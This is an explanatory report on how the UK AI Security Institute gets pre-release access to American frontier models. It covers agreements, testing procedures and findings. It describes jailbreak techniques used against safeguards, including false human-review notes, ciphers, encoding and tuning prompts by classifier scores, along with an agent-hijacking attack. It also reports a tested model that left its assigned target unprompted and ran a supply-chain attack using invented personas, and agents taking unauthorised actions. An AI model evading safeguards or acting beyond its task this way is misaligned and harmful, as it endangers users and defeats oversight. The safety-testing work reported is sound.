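# Giving allied governments' AI safety institutes access to unreleased frontier models

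## What does it mean to share an unreleased model with an allied government?

In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, before its release. They had no access to Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched the same month. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports on the letter, and The Indian Express adds that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

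The institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how much harm they could cause. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and Britain has no comparable developer under its own control (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent). To test most of the models it is concerned about, UK AISI therefore needs a foreign developer to give it access and the developer's home government not to block that access. In 2026, diplomats began to discuss whether American developers and the American government should give allied testers this access, and on what terms.

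### Why a developer holds a model back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft letters and write software, and a model that writes software well can usually find flaws in other people's code. Models acquire these abilities in training. Developers do not specify them in advance, so they have to measure them afterwards. When an outside body does some of this measuring before the public can use the model, it is usually called pre-release testing.

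An unreleased model is a finished or nearly finished one that its developer has not made available to the public. Often this is only because launch is days or weeks away and tests are still running. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" covering this period, in which developers share a model with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

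In other cases the developer, or its government, thinks the model is too dangerous for general use. The main worry in 2026 has been models' skill at hacking. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported for CNN that the administration asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities, and that OpenAI agreed. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, and came with relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A model can therefore be in daily use at a number of companies and still count as withheld. An ally excluded three weeks before a public launch loses three weeks of early access, but if there is no public launch, an ally that is not on the approved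 list may never see the model.

### Weights, queries and reports

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. A computer uses them to calculate every word the model produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer knowing, and can train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Handing over the weights is the fullest kind of sharing and the hardest to undo, because the developer has no way to take the file back.

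With query access, the model file stays on the developer's servers. The tester sends a prompt over a network connection, and the servers run the model and return an answer. The developer can log every exchange, limit how many the tester makes, and close the account.

This lets testers do much more than type questions into a chat window. To measure hacking skill, they build a simulated company network on their own computers and give the model a goal, such as reaching a particular file. The model answers with a command. The testers' software runs the command inside the simulation and sends the output back as the next prompt, and the loop continues for as long as the testers allow. UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes already use it.

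Testers who use a model on the developer's server cannot examine the computations behind an answer or retrain the model unless the developer builds them a way to do so. They also have to trust that the version they test is the one customers will get. Their questions are visible to the developer, which is awkward when a good question about, say, a nerve agent draws on secret knowledge.

The developer or the home government might also run the tests and give the ally only a report of the findings. The ally then has no access to the model and cannot leak it, but it also cannot repeat a doubtful test or look for a danger that the original testers had no reason to consider, such as a weakness in software that only the ally's health service runs.

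Most of the sharing in dispute between the United States and its allies is query access, which can be to different versions of a model. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. A tester who meets a refusal learns that the safeguard worked that time, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got round it. Developers therefore also supply safeguards-off versions, with the refusals or filters reduced. These show testers more of what the model can do, but they would also be worth more to a thief than the public version. The UK's AI Security Institute used versions with the cyber safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which the models had to break into a simulated network where the designers had deliberately planted no way in. Both models succeeded, as The Straits Times reported on 2 December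 in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

### The actors and their powers

| Actor | What it is | Can it compel access? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others) | Companies that train the models and hold the weights | They grant or refuse access, within the law and under pressure from Washington |
| UK AISI | British government testing institute | No, it must ask |
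| CAISI, since autumn 2026 CAISSI | Testing centre inside the US Commerce Department | No, it tests by agreement |
| US Commerce Department | Ministry in charge of most export controls | It can order a developer to cut off foreign users |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House office for cyber policy | It makes requests |
| EU AI Office | European Commission body that applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models | Yes, for models on the EU market |
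| International network | Group of national AI safety and security institutes | No, and it holds no models of its own |

Rishi Sunak's government launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its purpose was to test new types of AI before and after release, according to a speaker in a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's work did not cover bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse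 team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The same letter lists the institute's partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. When the institute asks for a dangerous model, these ties plausibly make it look safer to trust than a civilian ethics board, but also more obviously part of a foreign state.

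UK AISI gained no power to demand anything from developers when it was renamed. It depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. That goodwill has still given it considerable access. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

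Its American counterpart also works by agreement. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits an executive order of 29 September that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. The centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to 2024, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements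 allow for tests in classified settings. Its budget is about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts at roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's.

The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, can go further by using export law to stop a developer from serving foreigners. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to revoke access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) mentions this as a rare use of the power. The power does not by itself give any tester, American or allied, a right to see a model.

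In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's reporting as retold by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request turned allied access into a public dispute. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the commerce secretary had invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and another White House official to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. If that is right, the office also helps run the body that conducts the American review it wants allies to wait for.

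A request for access therefore carries different weight in Washington than in London. Trump's June order ruled out turning the voluntary process into a "licensing regime". A month later, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve which partners Anthropic and OpenAI give restricted models to. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A developer that turns down UK AISI loses some goodwill in Britain, while one considering whether to turn down the White House has just seen the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's product.

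Of the testing bodies in the table, only the EU's AI Office has a written right to demand access. Under the AI Act of 2024, it may run its own evaluations of a general-purpose model and require the developer to give it access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may fine a developer that refuses. But the Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that is not yet available there. The international network of institutes from countries such as France and Japan has no legal powers. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises with whatever access each can get.

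### Three questions in one dispute

The argument over Astra and Mythos 5.1 conflates three questions about an ally's access: whether to allow it, when, and in what form. As officials described it, the September request concerned timing. They wanted American tests to come first and did not ask for a permanent ban. Anthropic's limit on Mythos 5.1 raised the more basic question of whether a foreign government belonged on the list. It also raised the question of form, because the model had relaxed safeguards and access to it would not have been an early look at an ordinary product. A government could answer each question separately, for example by supporting allied access in principle, insisting on testing first, and then letting the ally only query a version with its filters on.

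UK AISI regained access 17 days after the request became public. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in remarks that The Indian Express reported, he said that a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

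A senior US official told Politico that the US government should review the models first because "they're American companies", and that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Financial Times reported in early September that some British officials suspect a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the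 Bank of England, wants more international cooperation in testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up work that does not depend on it, such as research on verification and support for British firms that test AI systems.

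## How does the US–UK testing partnership work?

UK AISI's access to American models depends on a few short documents. Some are agreements between the two governments, and others are between each institute and developers. None of the published texts gives UK AISI a right to see a particular model by a particular date.

### What the two governments agreed

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. It is still unclear exactly what the companies agreed to. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding meant to follow through on the summit's commitments, according to the ministerial statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

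The British government published a note of the memorandum's "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), instead of the full text. The note describes nearly everything as something the two sides "intend" to do. The institutes intended to build a shared approach to evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also intended to do technical research together, look into exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The note contains no promise about unreleased models. The governments could hardly have made one, because the models belonged to companies that had not signed the memorandum.

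The institutes also intended to share information across all their work, but only in accordance with national laws and contracts. For example, if UK AISI finds a flaw in an unreleased model and has promised the developer confidentiality, the memorandum does not free it from that promise. It can tell the American institute only if the developer's terms allow it. The summary at the top of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the two institutes as working "seamlessly" together, which is more than the memorandum guarantees.

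In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. One clause commits the institutes to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The clause does not mention joint testing or access to models. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The new focus shows in the institutes' shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation", whereas the 2024 note is about AI safety.

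The deal is legally weak. Its full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, creates no binding obligations and commits nobody to spend money. Either government can leave by giving notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the deal lapses after 180 days. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, so a trade dispute could stall it. The 2024 memorandum would probably survive such a dispute, because the governments wrote that they did not intend the new deal to affect existing agreements.

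### What the developers agreed

In August 2024, the American institute signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that address access more clearly than either intergovernmental text. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with its British partner. UK AISI could therefore have a role even in tests that the Americans arranged, though NIST did not say whether British staff would use the models themselves.

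Britain's technology ministry has published a memorandum with each of three developers, and the memorandums differ a good deal in what they offer the institute.

Anthropic's memorandum came first, in February 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services, science and start-ups. In its one sentence on UK AISI, the parties say they will continue their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks. They do not mention access before release.

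OpenAI signed its own memorandum with the UK government in July 2025. Under the government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will work together to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute and setting up a new programme for sharing technical information.

Google went furthest. In December, it agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The memorandum runs for 36 months. The parties did not define "priority", give a number of days, state that access comes before release, or specify which version of a model the institute would get. Even this agreement is with an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The AI Security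 Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum that the institute and Google DeepMind signed at the same time, which covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' reasoning.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, so the ministry and the companies may have unpublished contracts. Anthropic referred to such further arrangements as its "respective agreements" with the two institutes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The private terms plausibly require the institute to keep information secret but don't require the developer to supply every model. The Mythos 5.1 episode fits this interpretation. IT Pro noted that it was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release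 testing, but the British government did not directly criticise the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The government would probably have reacted more strongly if Anthropic had broken a contract.

### From checkpoint to report

UK AISI starts work on a test before it has the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year, explains that a launch is often imminent by the time staff get access, which makes it hard for them to check their own work. They therefore write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, and their research directors and outside advisers review them. The institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of writing down what an experiment will measure before running it. Staff leave the final prompts and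 settings open because these have to suit the particular model. They also run the same tasks on public models from time to time for comparison.

The developer then offers a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may change a lot before customers get it. A late checkpoint is closer to the product but leaves only days for testing. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that is similar enough to the final model, but it described how to define "similar enough" as an open question.

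Before testers get access, they and the developer agree on terms for confidentiality and use. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the usual legal tools: non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters, and rules about what testers may do. They also recommend accounts that expire automatically and give testers only the access their role requires. UK AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, since a developer with a record of the test questions could train its next model to do well on them. Inside the institute, only people on a named list may see material from a given test. Staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

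The testers then receive their accounts, sometimes with details of the filters and a version of the model without safeguards, and begin running tasks. Much of the testing is automated. Software puts questions to the model, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. The institute calibrates the automated marking against experts' scores. In other tasks the model works as an agent, using tools step by step towards a goal. The institute often sets these up as "capture the flag" challenges, which are easy to score because the model either finds a piece of text hidden in a target computer system or does not.

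Specialists also probe the model by hand, for example by asking it for help with each step of a particular crime. The most demanding studies measure how much the model adds by comparing the performance of people who attempt a task with its help and people who use existing tools such as internet search. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Few tests can include all of this, so UK AISI developed a system of tiers. If a result in one tier is worrying, UK AISI starts the next. It described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal to aim for.

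| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Prompting tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with studies of human volunteers | Several weeks |

Developers have sometimes allowed less time than even the light tier needs. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and that outside testers had only one week with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they are following the AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations.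 This is close to the 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order for the US government to examine a model itself.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. UK AISI's preregistration helps with the first problem, but it cannot help much when a model does something nobody planned for. A five-day test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompts.

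Some of the work avoids the problem because it is not tied to a launch. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week. The British testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with both institutes during critical phases, and both companies concluded that sustained work finds more than single evaluations do. These accounts come from the companies, which were proud of the partnerships, so they probably show access at its best.

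### Who gets the results

The institutes report their findings to the developer first, usually during testing. Whether they also share them with each other depends on the case. NIST described CAISI's 2025 evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic systems as "completed in partnership with" UK AISI, but the companies describe a looser arrangement. At OpenAI, CAISI looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent while UK AISI worked on the biological safeguards, and OpenAI described them as separate teams on separate projects. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the product itself after release. At Anthropic, each institute tested several versions of the same filters. The institutes clearly worked in parallel and with some coordination, but it is not clear from these accounts how much raw data they exchanged.

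The developer then decides whether to release the model, and UK AISI has no veto. Nor does UK AISI claim to certify models. In its account of its first year, it judged the science too immature for anyone to declare a system safe based on independent tests. Critics in Parliament think this gives developers too much freedom. In a Lords debate on 16 June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the account, but replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government, with the National Cyber Security Centre, had then advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

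Her answer points to a benefit that does not depend on a veto. If a government learns in advance that a new model is good at hacking, it can tell hospitals and banks to fix their systems before attackers have the model. This works only if the institute gets access early enough to leave time for those fixes.

Ministers have defended the voluntary approach. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that UK AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that existing law already made a number of those cases illegal. Later in the session he told another MP that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according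 to Westminster Brief. By August, however, after agents had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's own cyber tests, Narayan was declining to rule out legislation, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported.

After a test, the institute may publish a report, the developer may briefly mention the work in its own documents, or nothing may appear. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In a written answer carried by Parallel Parliament, Narayan declined to say. He wrote that, for commercial and security reasons, the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, although the institute aims to publish results where it can. Outsiders can therefore infer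 little from the absence of a report, because UK AISI may never have had the model or may have found something too sensitive to publish.

### What each form of access lets a tester learn

Charnock and colleagues sort access by how far testers can see into a model. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal values or train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them full use of the internal values and control over how further training works.

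Ordinary query access, with all safeguards on, lets testers measure what a normal customer could get out of the model. It is the right way to test the finished product, but refusals hide much of what the model can do. Testers who have to wait for the public version may also face prompt limits that prevent them from repeating a test often enough to trust the result.

A safeguards-off version, which developers often call "helpful-only", solves much of this. UK AISI considers access to such a version essential, alongside the version the public will get. Anthropic gave both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The unprotected version also helped them score harmful answers. If the unprotected version gives a detailed recipe and a tricked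 public version gives a vague one, the safeguards are still having some effect.

Many models write out their reasoning (the "chain of thought") before they answer, and reading it helps testers interpret a failure. A model that tries three approaches and gets stuck probably lacks the ability, but one that writes that the request looks dangerous and then gives a deliberately useless answer may well have it. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI a related kind of access by letting its testers read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations for signs of misuse. When an attack got through, the testers could see why the monitor had allowed it.

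Testers can find weaknesses in safeguards faster when they know how the safeguards work. Anthropic gave the institutes details of its safeguard architecture, a list of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that its policies prohibit. It also let them see the scores from its classifiers, the filters that rate how harmful an exchange looks. An ordinary attacker learns only that a filter blocked the message, but a tester who sees the score fall from, say, 0.95 to 0.70 after changing a few words knows that the change helped and can keep making similar changes until the message gets through.

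OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system so that British testers could continue after attempts that would have got a customer banned. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have none of these advantages. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the work to this access to non-public tools and safeguard details. Vulnerabilities found this way are real, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a criminal would have found them.

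Some grey-box methods would give testers more accurate numbers. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. Developers can let testers see these probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once:

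1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095

The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying together the probabilities of its pieces. This works only for an exact wording that the tester supplies. Because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, the method supplements repeated sampling but doesn't replace it.

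With fine-tuning access, testers can also train the model further on their own examples. If a few hundred examples bring out a dangerous skill, the model probably had it already and the safety training had only hidden it. UK AISI asked for this kind of access in its account of its first year. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed it among the things they had provided. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the two companies gave the institute black-box access to the models and something closer to grey-box access to the safeguards.

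White-box access goes further still, letting testers look for patterns inside the model that go with deception, or change its internal values directly to see whether hidden abilities appear. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered behaviour that prompting alone had missed. Some of the research they draw on used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so it is less certain how much the methods would add for the largest commercial models. Charnock and colleagues also think developers can probably manage the extra security risk, which a later section examines.

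One way to give testers deeper access without sending the weights abroad is to have them work on the developer's premises, where staff escort them and they read sensitive documents in a controlled room. They could then examine a model's internal values or internal test reports that the developer would not want to send to another country. But a government institute's testers would be using the developer's machines, which makes it harder to bring secret test questions.

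The other way is a sealed computing environment, or secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs a calculation without showing either side what the other has put in. In principle, UK AISI could test a model on classified questions about nerve agents without the developer seeing the questions or UK AISI seeing the model's weights. The technology is not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools still have to become more efficient at large calculations and easier to operate, and that enclaves need all parties online at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention on-site work or enclaves in their 2025 accounts.

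Testers also benefit from information beyond the model itself, such as what went into the training data or what the developer's own tests found. Without it, they may spend half of a one-week testing window rediscovering what the developer already knows. Even a little information can help. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

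### What remains unpublished

Neither the institutes nor the companies have published the agreements that govern individual tests. Outsiders therefore do not know whether a developer must give notice before it withdraws access, whether it can object to a published finding, or how long UK AISI may keep what it learns. Nor do they know whether a developer can forbid either institute to share a result with the other. The 2024 note makes information-sharing subject to contracts, so this may vary by company.

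It is also unclear who in the British government sees the results. The named lists that UK AISI described control who inside the institute can see the material from a test. Outside the institute, the findings feed into work with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. That could mean sharing a short briefing or a full technical report. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to hand over, because a method for getting past a model's safeguards helps the people who repair them but would also help an intelligence agency that wanted to use the model for its own purposes.

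How the institutes share information with developers is also unsettled. In its account of its first year, UK AISI said it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security, and how much of its testing method to reveal.

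## What have allied tests found that others had missed?

UK AISI has found faults and dangerous abilities in American models. Whether that justifies giving it access depends partly on whether somebody else, such as the developer or the American institute, would have found the same problems anyway. It also depends on what happens next, since a finding is worth little if the developer launches the model unchanged and nobody strengthens their defences. A finding can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, UK AISI might be alone in noticing a flaw that the developer then ignores, or it might persuade hospitals to patch their systems by repeating what the developer has already published.

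### Joint tests and broken safeguards

The British and American institutes began publishing joint tests in late 2024. UK AISI's blog index lists pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. These showed that two governments could test the same company's model together. They are weak evidence of what the British added, because nobody ran the same tests with only one institute. The institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

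In 2025 both companies described faults that the institutes had found in their safeguards. The most detailed example came from CAISI, the American institute, which found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into taking orders from someone other than its user. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already public. This is good evidence for outside testing but not for allied testing, because the developer's home government found the flaws.

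UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in some area. The institute found several that evaded OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve its monitors. The institute also found that some product configurations let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to the institute's reports with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers.

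UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. VentureBeat reported that red teams (testers who play the attacker) exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and it gave much of the credit to UK AISI's access to the model's internal reasoning. It also reported that engineers deployed fixes before launch. OpenAI did not say how many of UK AISI's dozen or more reports it had dealt with by then.

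Anthropic described the attacks in more detail but gave no count. In one, testers added a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and the material got past the filter. In others, they used ciphers or broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak hid the whole exchange from the filters by encoding it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that class of attack instead of patching the one example. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account. It said that the institutes found faults both before and after deployment, but did not specify when each was found.

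Safeguards improved over this time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that UK AISI needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a 40-fold increase. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched the institute's red team at work. The reporter's article, carried by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reports that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

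### Simulated attacks on company networks

Most of UK AISI's prominent results in 2026 measure how well models can hack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. The main test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps, from finding out what was on it to taking it over completely, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

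Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to finish any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. It failed in a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle those systems.

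The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier British report had put that GPT-5.5 result at 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

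Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, so the measure is rough. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the newer one could still lead by three or more successes by chance in up to about one case in eight. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

In December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, the simulated network with no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate zones, for corporate systems, management and research. A model starts without login details and has to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's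 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. UK AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Mistakes in the simulation may explain part of the surprise. The institute had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching. However, The Straits Times reported that UK AISI told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved them.

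### A model that attacks the wrong target

Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI gave the model hacking tasks in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In some runs, the model left its assigned target and, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will use.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a supply chain attack. The model picked a third-party program and wrote malicious code for it. It invented people to submit the code, made harmless contributions first to build trust, and posted supportive comments under other false names. The simulated reviewer accepted the code.

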